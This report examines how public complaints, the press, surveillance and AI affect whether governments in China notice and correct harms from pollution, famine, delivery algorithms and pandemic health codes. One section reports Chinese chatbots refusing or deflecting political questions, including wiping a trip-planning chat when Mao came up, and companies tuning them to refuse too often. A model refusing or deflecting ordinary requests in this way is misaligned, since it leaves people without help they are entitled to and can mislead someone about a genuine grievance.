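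The regulators already had the emissions data, but the public complaints showed them that members of the public had noticed the violations and might do something about them. Buntaine and colleagues conclude that public complaints moved regulators' attention from economic growth to preventing unrest. In line with this, regulators closer to the end of their five-year terms, and so to a possible promotion, had more violations in their cities before the experiment and reacted more strongly to public complaints.

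The researchers also looked for other explanations. The posts did not prompt more complaints from other citizens, and they found no sign that firms had tampered with the monitors. Regulators also didn't neglect other plants to deal with those in the experiment. Plants in the no-complaint group did about equally well in cities where volunteers targeted 95% of plants and in cities where they targeted 70%.

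In the county experiment, threatening to go to higher officials raised the reply rate to letters about the benefit by 8 points. Volunteers made the same threat in half of the direct messages, saying they would go to higher officials if the regulator didn't resolve the matter, but it made no clear difference. The likely reason is that this threat works best when higher officials don't already know about the problem. The ministry already had the emissions readings and the 12369 complaints, whereas a provincial government would probably never hear about one family's application in one county.

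The conditions for public complaint were unusually good. The central government had declared a "war on pollution" and encouraged citizens to take part, and the posts named a factory without calling for a gathering, so they stayed within what censors tolerate. Most large plants already had the necessary equipment and had switched it off to save energy, so complying was fairly cheap. By contrast, an agency that has to repay thousands of people after a faulty calculation has much more to lose by admitting the error. The experiment also made only a small share of complaints public, and officials might take less notice if public complaints became routine.

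### Famine and the press

The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known argument that publicity and elections force governments to act. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine. Most famines threaten only a small part of the population, and a government can usually prevent one at modest cost, for instance by offering temporary paid work so that people can buy food. A dictator can let people starve and stay in power, but a government that faces voters and critical newspapers has a strong reason to prevent famine.

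Sen argues that the press also supplies information, which it did not need to do in the pollution experiment. During the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward of 1958, local officials reported imaginary harvests. According to Sen, the government believed it had 100 million tonnes more grain than it did. It kept its policies for three years, while tens of millions of people died. Pan and Chen cite Kung and Chen (2011), who found that provincial leaders with more to gain from promotion were more likely to falsify grain figures, and that this led to higher death rates.

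*The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) compared 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. It found that state governments handed out more food and spent more on disaster relief after poor harvests and floods in states where people read more newspapers. Comparing states within one democracy avoids part of the problem with comparing whole countries, which cannot establish that the press made the difference because democracies and dictatorships differ in many other ways. The effect came mainly from newspapers in regional languages, which are more likely than national ones to cover a local crop failure and to reach the people it affects. States with many newspaper readers may also have better-organised voters, which may explain some of the effect.

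Critics of Sen's claim have pointed to famines under elected governments. People starved in Sudan in 1988, during a civil war, and in Malawi in 2002. In Niger in 2005, the elected president denied there was a famine while foreign television showed starving children. Historians still argue about whether Bihar, in India, had a famine in 1966–67. Defenders of Sen can reply that some of these countries were not functioning democracies, but the claim can't be tested if every famine counts as proof that a democracy wasn't functioning. A one-party state can also prevent famine, as Kenya did after the drought of 1984.

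Sen also recognised that a free press can be good at stopping a sudden disaster and poor at stopping a slow one that does more damage. Drèze and Sen, in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), estimated that India's ordinary death rate, which was higher than China's, led to more extra deaths every eight years than China's entire famine. India's newspapers were free to write about chronic hunger, but it rarely made the news because it wasn't getting worse from week to week. The same is likely to be true of harms from deployed AI systems. A wave of false debt notices would make a good newspaper story, but a ranking program that slightly harms many job applicants each year would not.

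### What carries over to AI

In the pollution experiment, regulators already knew the legal limit, the amount of pollution and the plant responsible, so the effect of pressure could be measured separately from the effect of new information. Hardly any deployed AI system has an equivalent of the emissions monitor. A benefits agency can count the letters its formula generates each hour, but it has no count of how many are wrong. Complaints about the formula therefore have to provide that information as well as pressure.

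Private complaints about an algorithm could be more valuable than those in the experiment, because a single well-documented complaint might be enough if officials don't know that a formula is wrong and would be willing to fix it. Publicity would also do more when nobody is measuring the harm. In the experiment, a post about a factory gave other citizens little information that they couldn't have found on a website. But when someone posts about an impossible debt, other people who received the same debt letter can learn that the mistake may not be theirs, and a journalist can then collect their cases. No one has repeated the experiment with an algorithm, so neither prediction has direct evidence.

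The response to a complaint also depends on whom it accuses. The volunteers asked a regulator to act against a factory, and the regulator could take credit for doing so. A complaint about a company's hiring software or delivery app is similar if a regulator has power over the company. When a government agency runs the system, the complaint often goes to the agency that caused the harm, or to officials whose careers depend on that agency. This is closer to the case of the prefecture in the leaked emails, where officials were least likely to pass accusations against their own government up to their superiors.

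An agency could build a rough equivalent of the emissions monitor by checking a random sample of decisions by hand. Suppose the agency in the earlier illustration, which makes 100,000 decisions a month, checks 1,000 of them. If 0.5% of its decisions are normally wrong, it should find about five mistakes. A fault that makes another 2% wrong would raise the number to about 25, which is far too many to be chance. The agency would notice the fault in the first month, even if every victim were too frightened to complain. An analyst who only counted complaints needed 25 months to notice it when fear silenced 80% of genuine complainants.

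Such a check requires a right answer to compare with. An inspector can compare a woman's debt with her payslips, but two inspectors may disagree about whether a chatbot gave harmful advice or which of two applicants deserved an interview. The results also have to go directly to somebody outside the agency. Otherwise its managers can leave out the worst cases, as the environmental bureaus could leave out the worst hours. Even an accurate count would not make anybody act on it. A third of China's monitored plants broke their limits in 2019, although anyone could look up the readings online.

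## Whether surveillance and machine learning can replace voiced complaint

A government that recorded everyone's messages, payments and movements might hope to find harms without relying on people willing to complain or on random checks by honest inspectors. If software could work out from those records who was in trouble and why, the government could ban all complaints and still discover a faulty debt formula.

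### The case for watching everyone

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known argument of this kind in 2018. As Farrell describes it, Harari thought that authoritarian governments could gather vast amounts of data on what people say and do, then use machine learning to find out what they want and manipulate it. He thought the wish to centralize all information, which had handicapped dictatorships in the twentieth century, could become their main advantage.

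Some recent warnings about AI and autocracy are more about force than knowledge. Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, arguing that autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to their cruelty that AI would not have. But an autocrat whose machines obeyed every order could still be unaware that a benefits formula was wrong.

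Roberts makes the stronger point about knowledge, though she also expects citizens to use AI to fight back. She told Truex that a government could automate reading huge amounts of information, and would then depend less on people whose incentives differ from its own. In the leaked Chinese emails, a prefecture passed on only 22% of the complaints that accused it of wrongdoing. If a model in the provincial capital read the original complaints, the prefecture could not leave any out. In the earlier illustration, this would cut the wait for an alarm from nine months to one.

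### Training on distorted reports

In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) replied to Harari that officials will falsify figures their careers depend on, and that a model trained on false figures produces false results. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their warning that AI can weaken autocrats by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies".

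An invented example shows how this could happen with a benefits formula. A ministry trains a model to predict which offices make the most mistakes, using past corrections as examples of mistakes. In one district, people complain, and the office corrects 50 decisions a year. In another, people are too frightened to complain, so the office corrects none. The model rates the second office as reliable, and the ministry sends its inspectors to the first, where they find more mistakes. The next year's data then make the second office look even better by comparison.

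The argument is weaker for data that officials don't produce. When China connected its air monitors directly to the ministry, much of the falsification disappeared. Officials don't produce social media posts either, but the people who write them have their own reasons to hide things. In a survey of 523 Chinese social media users reported in *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% said they censored themselves at least a little, partly to avoid having posts deleted, losing their accounts or being summoned by the police.

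### How repression spoils the data

Eddie Yang, in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, tested what such caution does to AI. He measured how accurately AI censors posts, a job that a repressive government certainly wants it to do well. Farrell and Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a blog post by the writer Cory Doctorow, describe the design in a 2023 draft:

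1. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo. They dated from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, before companies had to censor certain posts about it.
2. He scored the posts with a program that a real Chinese social media company used to judge political sensitivity.
3. He used the scores to simulate what the data would look like if people had held back or disguised the views that the program would flag.
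4. He compared how accurate the AI was under different amounts of repression.
5. He simulated a crisis in which people stopped hiding their views.

A draft paper, whose abstract is quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), found that AI censored less accurately the more repression there was. The loss of accuracy was larger in a crisis, when "people reveal their true preferences". AI would therefore help censors least when posts were most dangerous to the government.

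Adding more data of the same kind made almost no difference. Suppose that 10,000 in every million people would like to post about a faulty formula, but fear stops 99% of them and the other 100 only hint at the problem. Collecting ten times as many posts gives the censor 1,000 examples, but they are all hints. If a scandal then makes people angry enough to write plainly, the censor's AI will have been trained on almost no plain complaints.

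Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where China's censors could not delete anything, significantly improved the AI's accuracy because they contained language that people avoided on Weibo. But the AI was still far less accurate than it would have been with a full set of uncensored posts, according to Pluralistic. Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, gives a likely reason. People inside China use puns and coded phrases to get past the censors, while people on Western platforms write differently. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, advises Chinese users of those platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that censors cannot collect coded phrases from their posts.

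Pluralistic treats the early pandemic posts as a record of what people really thought, but by 2020 Weibo's users had lived with censorship for many years and were probably already leaving things out. The damage from repression may therefore be greater than the experiment found. But it may be smaller with today's language models, which are trained on text from all over the world before anyone trains them to recognise sensitive posts, so they start out with some of the information that the Twitter data added. This is an inference that a new experiment would need to confirm.

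Law goes further and writes, "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". His own example suggests censors can catch up quickly. In September 2025, microphones at a parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Chinese social media users discussed it eagerly until the authorities suppressed the subject. One man joked to a colleague about Xi and "immortality" on the messaging app WeChat, but the colleague never received the message.

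Yang's results are about censorship, and applying them to harm detection is conjecture. An AI that misses coded insults to the leader might still recognise a complaint about a wrong bill, because people are less afraid to write one. The experiment supports the narrower prediction that AI will be least reliable at detecting grievances people have learned not to mention. Those grievances almost certainly include mistakes by a police system, but may not include a false debt notice from a small lender.

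### Fewer protests without knowing their cause

Surveillance can keep order even if it is a poor way to find out what people think. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of Chinese security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI with 9,267 news reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. Agencies bought more of the technology, and more high-resolution cameras, just after local unrest. Agencies that had bought more AI went on to hire fewer police staff, and more of the new staff had skilled desk jobs.

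Agencies buy the technology where they expect trouble, so comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside police control. Weather that usually leads to unrest led to less of it in prefectures that already had more police AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. This makes it more likely that the policing itself reduced unrest, rather than these prefectures being richer or more modern.

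The evidence comes from news reports, so if police with better technology also keep reporters away, reported unrest could fall more than actual unrest. Beraja and colleagues argue that the Chinese authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest, and that their counts are close to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. The first claim is in tension with King, Pan and Roberts's finding that censors were especially likely to delete posts about protests, although that finding concerned social media rather than news.

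Beraja and colleagues also say that their results don't mean China's stability is mainly due to AI. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that protests over unpaid wages, land seizures and pollution continue there.

Beraja and colleagues suggest that surveillance technology lets a government identify likely protesters in advance, crack down on them and deter others. The police can do this without knowing whether people are angry about stolen land or a faulty formula. Suppose the same formula produces false bills in two cities. In one, 500 people gather outside the debt office, and officials come out to ask what they want. In the other, the police visit the organisers the night before and the protest doesn't happen. The second city has less unrest, but its debt office doesn't find out about the false bills. The police could ask the organisers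 about their grievance and pass it on, but they have little reason to once they have prevented the protest.

### The calibration dilemma

A government that uses software to find its opponents has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the software flags them. Lowering this threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, who may then turn against the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call this tradeoff the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

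Mistakes are common because real opponents are rare. Suppose a system scans a million people, of whom 100 are real targets, and is right 99% of the time about targets and everyone else alike. It flags

100 × 0.99 = 99 real targets, and

999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 other people.

Suppose a government screens a million people for 100 targets, using a system that wrongly flags one in a hundred innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags would be real targets. With only ten targets, the figure would be about one in a thousand. The government could raise the threshold. If that reduced wrong flags to one in a thousand, the system would flag only about 1,000 innocent people, but it might then catch only 70 of the 100 targets.

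Better AI would still make some errors, as Anastasopoulos and Lian argue, but their claim that no amount of computing power can change the arithmetic is too strong. A system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag about 100 real targets and 100 other people, whom a police force could easily check by hand. Adding a second test with the same 99% accuracy as the first would do nearly as well, leaving 98 targets and 100 others, if the two tests' mistakes were unrelated. However, two programs that use the same messages and camera footage will often make the same mistakes.

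Their other reasons are harder to overcome with computing power. People change their behaviour when they learn what the system looks for, by leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang. Local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want calm and exaggerate them when they want vigilance. Private suppliers may overstate how reliable their products are. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that surveillance is much more reliable for confirming the identity of someone the police already suspect. Their evidence is arithmetic and cases from China, Russia and Iran, which shows how the dilemma can arise but not how often it does.

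In the example, the 9,999 people wrongly flagged are also victims of a deployed AI system. The police may question them, refuse them travel or watch their families. They have good reason to keep quiet, because complaining draws more police attention. Many will never learn that a computer flagged them. They therefore drop out at the second, third or fourth of the seven steps between a harm and its correction.

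Their silence can also make the system worse. Suppose the police treat every flag as correct unless the person successfully appeals, and 5% of those wrongly flagged do so. The police correct 500 cases and keep 9,499 innocent people on file as genuine targets. If they train the next version on that file, its training data will contain 96 false examples for every real one. If a wrongly flagged person stops going out after a police visit, the system will even appear to have deterred a troublemaker.

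Anastasopoulos and Lian expect a backlash when a system wrongly flags people, and China's pandemic health codes are one of their main examples. The backlash can follow a period of silence in which the authorities get little warning, because people who each kept quiet may protest together once they discover how many others the system has flagged.

### Searching records for harm

Software that searched for wrong decisions would have an easier task than software that searches for dissidents, because wrong decisions can be much more common. In the earlier illustration, 2,000 of an agency's 100,000 monthly decisions were wrong. A program that was right 99% of the time would flag 1,980 of those and 980 sound ones, so about two out of three flags would be correct. But the 99% figure is invented, and none of the studies above tested whether AI can find harm this way, so what follows is reasoning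 about what different records contain.

Complaints are the easiest to use. A language model could read every letter and group them by decision instead of by office. But it could not recover complaints that people never wrote, and surveillance makes people write fewer. If fear of being watched halved the genuine complaints in the illustration, the wait for an alarm would grow from one month to four. The model would have to filter out three-quarters of the other complaints to bring the wait back to one month.

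Purchase and bank records exist whether or not anyone complains. If people bought less food after receiving debt letters, the records would show that the letters were causing hardship. But a correct debt causes hardship too, so the agency would still have to check whether the sums were right. If it had calculated the debts by spreading annual earnings evenly over the year, payslips would show whether they were correct. A simple program could compare each fortnight's actual pay with the average, without using a language model or monitoring purchases. Someone would only have to think of running the comparison and be willing to look at the result.

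Health records are better suited to medical harm, because they often include the injury. If a dosing program gave patients too much of a blood-thinning drug, dangerous bleeding would become more common in hospitals that used it than in similar hospitals that didn't. An analyst could see this even if every patient blamed bad luck. Ruling out other differences between the hospitals would take some time, and the method would fail if managers discouraged doctors from recording their mistakes. It would also produce false alarms. A government that tracked 100 kinds of illness for each of 1,000 systems would make 100,000 comparisons, so an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 100 false alarms.

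Records are least useful where nobody writes down what should have happened. A woman's bank statements include her salary but not what she might have earned if a job site had shown her better vacancies, so detecting such harms still requires an audit.

The government also needs a model that can discuss what it finds. Roberts told Truex that the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes refused to answer or got things wrong when she used it to analyse legal documents from China. If a ministry used such a model to summarise the complaints it received, the model might omit or misreport those about the government, even if it summarised the rest well.

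Training data could cause subtler errors. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang points out that more than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, so AI trained in Chinese relies heavily on text from the state-controlled internet. Yang and Roberts write in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that such text can also affect AI developed in democracies.

### Chatbots that avoid political subjects

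People who are afraid to ask a neighbour or a lawyer about a suspicious bill may ask a chatbot instead. China's rules for generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Pan told Truex that Chinese models clearly changed after the rules came out, and stopped answering questions about the people and events that China censors.

A chatbot can apply such restrictions in the middle of an ordinary task. Pan was using DeepSeek to plan her relatives' visit to the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong, who had some connection with that part of the wall, came up, the whole chat disappeared, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted. She says nobody knows how common this is.

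Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models were more likely to refuse political requests about China than about other countries, and they suggest why the restrictions spread so far. A state censorship system has some reason to leave criticism alone, since officials can learn from it. A company that builds a chatbot gets little from that information but risks punishment if the chatbot says too much, so it is safer for the company if the chatbot refuses too often. The models refused some plain criticism even though they could distinguish it from organising.

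Refusals also differed by language. In Chinese, the models were more likely to deflect the question than to refuse openly. A woman with a complaint about her bill knows to look for help elsewhere if she gets an open refusal, but if she gets general advice about budgeting, she may conclude that nothing is wrong with the bill.

Liu and colleagues tested political requests, and neither their experiments nor Pan's anecdote shows what happens to people who report harm from an automated system. If Chinese chatbots help with ordinary disputes but become less helpful when officials are to blame, they would increase complaints about late parcels and broken lifts but add few about a state formula. The formula's faults would then be harder to pick out.

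The effect could extend beyond China, because companies and public bodies elsewhere also build services on Chinese models that anyone can download. Liu and colleagues found the extra caution about China even in these open models, but could not tell whether it came from regulation or from developers' other choices. A foreign housing office that used such a model to draft tenants' letters might never notice the caution, since most of the letters would have nothing to do with China.

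Outsiders would find any of this hard to measure. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, but Liu and colleagues note that only the user sees a refusal. The company may keep a record of the conversation, however, and a government could demand it. For a while, such records might be an excellent source of private complaints, since people tell chatbots things they would never post. Once users learned that the government was reading their conversations, the frightened ones would stop complaining, and the government would again have to guess what their silence meant.

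## How China has found and corrected failures of algorithms

China's two best-known corrections of automated systems were to food-delivery apps, which private companies run, and the pandemic health code, which the state ran. In both cases people complained openly, the police detained some of those who organised or protested, and the system then changed. The order of events helps to distinguish between what the authorities learned from the complaints and what they did under pressure from them.

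### A time limit that kept shrinking

Meituan and Ele.me dominated Chinese food delivery in 2020. Their algorithms assigned orders to riders and set a time limit for each delivery, and riders who missed the limit lost money. In a magazine investigation translated into English by the collective Chuang (2020), a former manager of a Meituan delivery station recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018.

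Delivery time limits shrank partly because riders met them. If a trip takes 40 minutes at a lawful speed and the app allows 38, riders might run a few red lights and arrive in 36. An algorithm that learns from those trips will treat 36 minutes as normal and tighten the limit again. Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) describes this vicious cycle, in which riders raced to meet a target and then found it lower the next time. Riders who saw no point in complaining and rode faster instead therefore added to the evidence that the limit was reasonable.

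The injuries were publicly known. In Shanghai in 2017, an accident involving a delivery rider seriously injured or killed someone every two and a half days, according to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'*. Riders were also protesting. China Labour Bulletin, a workers' rights group, counted ten strikes by food-delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019, according to Chuang. But the police blamed the accidents on bad riding. Cities monitored and fined individual riders, and officers who stopped a rider often delivered the food themselves so the customer wouldn't have to wait. In terms of the seven steps from a harm to its correction, officials had noticed the harm but had not attributed it to the system.

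### From an exposé to a regulation

On 8 September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", after six months of interviews with riders, company staff and academics. The article connected the accidents, the fines and the impossible routes, some of which led through walls, to the same algorithms. *Renwu* belongs to a state-owned publisher, but in March censors had deleted its interview with Ai Fen, one of the first doctors to share information about Covid-19, within hours of publication. The article about riders stayed up and drew more than three million views on Weibo, and state media reprinted it.

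Both companies responded the next day. Ele.me said it would let customers give a rider five or ten extra minutes and would stop punishing riders with good records for lateness. Meituan apologised, added eight minutes of flexible time to each delivery, and promised lower penalties and longer limits in bad weather. Meituan's ability to add the eight minutes overnight suggests that it already knew what was wrong and that the magazine article mostly put pressure on it to act. Readers, and probably many officials, also learned from the article why riders broke the rules.

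The public criticized the concessions, complaining that Ele.me had made customers responsible for its own deadlines. One Weibo user predicted that riders would use the extra minutes to take more orders instead of slowing down. In January 2021, an Ele.me rider set himself on fire because the company had withheld 5,000 yuan (about $770) in wages.

*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces the official response to the *Renwu* exposé. In July 2021, seven government bodies told the platforms to assess deliveries with a "moderate algorithm", which weighs several factors and gives riders more time, instead of the "strictest algorithm". The same document called for riders to earn at least the minimum wage and encouraged them to join social and injury insurance schemes. All three measures addressed problems that *Renwu* had described. In August,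 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules on recommendation algorithms. One article covered algorithms that assign work and required them to protect workers' pay and rest.

Riders who tried to organise for the same improvements fared much worse. Sheehan and Du report that the police detained workers who attempted independent strikes. The best-known organiser, Chen Guojiang, ran chat groups where thousands of riders shared advice and grievances. The police detained him in February 2021, and he faced a charge of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble". Five months later the government adopted a policy addressing many of these grievances. Sheehan and Du call this a long-standing playbook, in which the state arrests organisers and also deals with the cause of the anger.

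*Renwu* was lucky to publish its article when the political mood was already turning against large technology companies, which had gained more influence and independence than the Communist Party liked. In November 2020 the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant, a financial company linked to Ele.me's owner, Alibaba. Meituan later had to pay an antitrust fine of about $530 million. Attacking the delivery platforms therefore supported something the government already wanted to do. Sheehan and Du suspect that the article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier, but they think it unlikely that any official ordered it.

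This makes it hard to say how much the exposé achieved by itself. The government might have regulated Meituan in 2021 without it, but a campaign about monopolies and data might not have produced a rule about how long riders get to make a delivery. The exposé probably had more effect on what the rules covered than on the government's willingness to make them.

### How much changed for riders

The algorithms did change. Companies had to file descriptions of them with the regulator, and Meituan said in its filing that it calculates a delivery time in four ways and shows the longest. An employee at one of the two companies told Sheehan or Du that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. But in November 2021, four months after the official guidance, riders interviewed by AFP reporters Seow and Zhang (2021) were still losing pay when a restaurant was slow. One of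 them, Chen Mingqiang, said, "It's useless to complain." Meituan replied that riders could contest unfair fines.

The fines lasted much longer. 赵 (2026), in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, a report for a Chinese business newspaper, describes how Meituan phased them out. In 2022 the company began to replace fines with a rating system for riders who work for its contractors. Freelancers made up about 70% of its active riders, but it didn't start a similar trial for them until December 2024, in Quanzhou. In August 2025 it announced that all late fines would end by the end of the year. For most riders, the change therefore came about five years after the exposé.

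赵 attributes the delay to the risk that a platform giving riders more time on its own would lose customers to a faster rival. The official guidance also set no common standard and no regular monitoring, and companies did as much as suited them in each city. A scandal can get a quick concession from one company, but it cannot easily keep all of its competitors to the same promise for years.

The table compares some of the complaints in *Renwu* with the situation in late 2026. It draws on 赵, Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), and two reports from the state news agency Xinhua, *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) and 邢 and 张's *从“红灯停表”看算法向善* (2026).

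| Complaint in 2020 | Change by late 2026 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for late deliveries | Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale, the successor to Ele.me, no longer fine riders | Meituan riders lose points instead, and repeated lateness can lead to retraining or a suspension |
| Time limits that riders could meet only by running red lights | In parts of several cities the clock stops while the rider waits | Some lights are not connected, and the pause works only with the platform's own navigation |
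| Riders take the blame for slow restaurants | These delays no longer lower a rider's score | Riders are paid by the order, so they earn nothing while they wait |
| Little or no insurance for injuries | A scheme that costs riders nothing went nationwide in July 2026 and had 34.59 million members by the end of that month | It covers only injuries that happen during an order |

Penalizing lateness with points instead of fines can still reduce riders' pay. Zhao Xuena, a Meituan rider, told China Daily that the system doesn't give priority to riders with low scores when it assigns orders, so lateness would still reduce her wages. Another rider in the same report preferred points because she would not have to rush as much.

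The red-light pause does correct the fault that *Renwu* described, but only modestly. According to Meituan, it applied to 4.24 million orders in Beijing between 13 August and 5 November 2026 and added an average of 45 seconds to each. Most of the praise for it comes through state media or the companies. Li Yipeng, a rider in Suzhou, says in both Sixth Tone's article and Xinhua's that riders no longer need to run red lights. 邢 and 张 asked riders at a Beijing junction and got more mixed answers. One wanted the clock to stop at every light. Others used a different map app and had not bothered to switch the function on.

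Meanwhile riders' pay fell. 郑 (2026), in *外卖大战“停火”，今夏无“爆单”*, interviewed more than ten riders in Beijing in July 2026. They reported that pay per order had dropped from 8 or 9 yuan the previous summer to 3 or 4, and that most had lost between a third and a half of their income. One had earned 124 yuan in seven hours. The main cause was the end of a price war, not the algorithm. The platforms had spent roughly 173 billion yuan on subsidies in 2025, according to City News Service's *Food-Delivery Price War That Served Up One-Yuan Coffee Faces New Curbs*, and these subsidies had attracted many new riders. When the subsidies ended, there were too few orders for the number of riders.

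Lower pay can undo what the new time limits were meant to achieve. To earn 200 yuan, a rider has to make about 24 deliveries at 8.5 yuan an order, but about 57 at 3.5 yuan. At the lower rate, the rider has a strong reason to hurry even if nobody fines lateness. One of the men 郑 met had a fresh scrape on his leg from colliding with a three-wheeled cart while rushing through the lunchtime peak.

The best measure of whether the changes made riders safer would be accidents per million deliveries, before and after. Accounts of the reforms instead give figures for delivery times, fines and insurance enrolment. *Beyond Datafied Labor* is a student's 2024 survey of 83 riders in Shenzhen, 56% of whom admitted breaking traffic rules to avoid being late. The sample was small and not random, but the result suggests that riders were still under strong pressure to rush four years after the exposé.

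Redress for individuals has also been uneven. Under the new insurance, a young rider in Ningxia who injured a knee ligament learned he was entitled to about 28,000 yuan. Wang Fumin, who had delivered food for twelve years, got a cold reception when he sought compensation for an injury. He went to court and found that it was unclear who employed him, according to The Paper's *谁是我的“老板”？* (2026). The headline of 吴 (2026), *大学教师当外卖骑手*, describes a university teacher working as a rider who, after a crash, had complained for 17 months without settling his compensation.

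Public attention may explain why some workers get help and others don't. Couriers for online supermarkets do much the same job as food-delivery riders but have rarely been in the news. *骑手新职业时代，小象盒马们掉队了* (景行, 2026) reports that one of them delivered more than 800 orders in April 2026, earned almost 3,000 yuan, and took home one yuan after deductions for rent, his electric bike, fines and other charges. A courier for Sam's Club said the system deducted 200 yuan for a delivery ten minutes late and 400 for the next. These are individual accounts, and the supermarkets may differ from food delivery in other ways. But fines for lateness were still normal for supermarket couriers in 2026, although journalists had made them notorious in food delivery by 2020.

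### Red codes

The health code was a state system, although companies such as Alibaba supplied much of the technology. During the pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to travel or enter public places. A green code let them through, while a yellow or red one could mean quarantine.

A person with a red code noticed the harm at once and, unlike most people harmed by algorithms, knew that a computer was involved, but she didn't know why her code was red. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a system tuned to catch every possible infection, which put healthy people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. Such mistakes were hard to prove from outside, because a code could turn red when its owner had passed near an infected stranger, and she couldn't check whether she had.

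The explanation was easier to find in Henan province in 2022. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings in April, and depositors from around the country planned to go to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. In June their health codes turned red. Some had not left home and had only scanned a picture of a Zhengzhou code that someone had sent them. An infection in Zhengzhou could not explain a red code hundreds of kilometres away, and these people all had accounts at one of the banks.

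The depositors compared cases online, journalists reported them, and even commentators who usually support the government objected. On 22 June the city's disciplinary authorities announced that officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, 871 of whom had not come to Zhengzhou. The authorities punished five officials, and the two who had made the decision lost their posts. National health officials said that nobody was allowed to change a person's code for reasons unrelated to the epidemic.

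This correction of a state system was fast, with punishments about ten days after the outcry, but it was narrow. The investigators dealt with an abuse by city officials, whom the central government could disown, and did not change the rules that produced unexplained red codes everywhere else. The correction also did not give the depositors their savings. On 10 July hundreds of them protested outside the central bank's branch in Zhengzhou, where unidentified men in white shirts beat them. The next day the authorities announced that repayments would begin, starting with the smallest accounts.

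### How far the protests ended the controls

The wider system lasted until the end of the year. In October 2022 a protester hung banners from Sitong Bridge in Beijing that attacked the controls and called Xi Jinping a dictator. On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Crowds gathered in several cities for what became known as the White Paper protests, after the blank sheets of paper some protesters held up. On 7 December the government allowed most infected people to isolate at home and stopped requiring a health code for most public places. Police detained or pressured some participants, and censors suppressed discussion of the protests.

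It is tempting to conclude that the protests ended the controls, and Anastasopoulos and Lian present the reversal as a response to a backlash. They also mention mounting economic and administrative strain, and there are good reasons to give that a lot of weight:

- The government had begun to ease its rules on 11 November, two weeks before the protests, when it shortened quarantines and stopped tracing the contacts of contacts.
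- The Omicron variant was spreading faster than the controls could contain it. By late November China was recording about 40,000 infections a day, the most since the pandemic began.
- The economy grew by only 3% in 2022, against a target of about 5.5%, while local governments were paying for constant mass testing.

Other evidence suggests that the protests did matter. The December measures went much further than the November ones and came only ten days after the largest protests. The government also dropped the controls at the start of winter, when many old people were not fully vaccinated, so it seems unlikely that it was following a long-planned schedule. According to European officials, Xi told a visiting EU leader at the start of December that the protesters were mainly students frustrated after three years of Covid, and that Omicron was less deadly. His mentioning both suggests that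 he thought both mattered.

The virus would probably have forced the government to choose between making lockdowns much harsher and ending them. The protests made harsher lockdowns more dangerous for the government, so lockdowns probably ended more abruptly and weeks or a few months earlier than they otherwise would have. No one can confirm this, because the leaders' discussions are secret and there is no way to observe what would have happened without the protests.

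The protests worked far more by putting pressure on the government than by informing it. The leadership had already received almost three years of reports about lockdowns, and the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up gave no details about faulty health codes. The crowds did show officials how many people were angry enough to take the risk, and that they were in several cities at once. The government then stopped using the codes for most purposes, without finding out which rules had wrongly turned people's codes red. This protected people from future mistakes but did nothing for those the codes had already confined.

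### The registry and the duty to accept complaints

China has since built complaint into its rules for algorithms. The recommendation-algorithm rules took effect on 1 March 2022, and their main provisions on complaints and oversight work as follows:

1. Under Article 22, a company must give users an easy way to appeal and the public an easy way to complain. It has to publish its procedure and deadlines, deal with complaints promptly and report the result to the person who complained.
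2. A company whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file details and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration, and update them when the system changes.
3. The regulator publishes a general description of each algorithm. It released the first batch in August 2022.

Article 15 of the interim rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, imposes a similar duty to handle complaints. Article 18 also gives users the right to report a service to the authorities if it breaks the rules.

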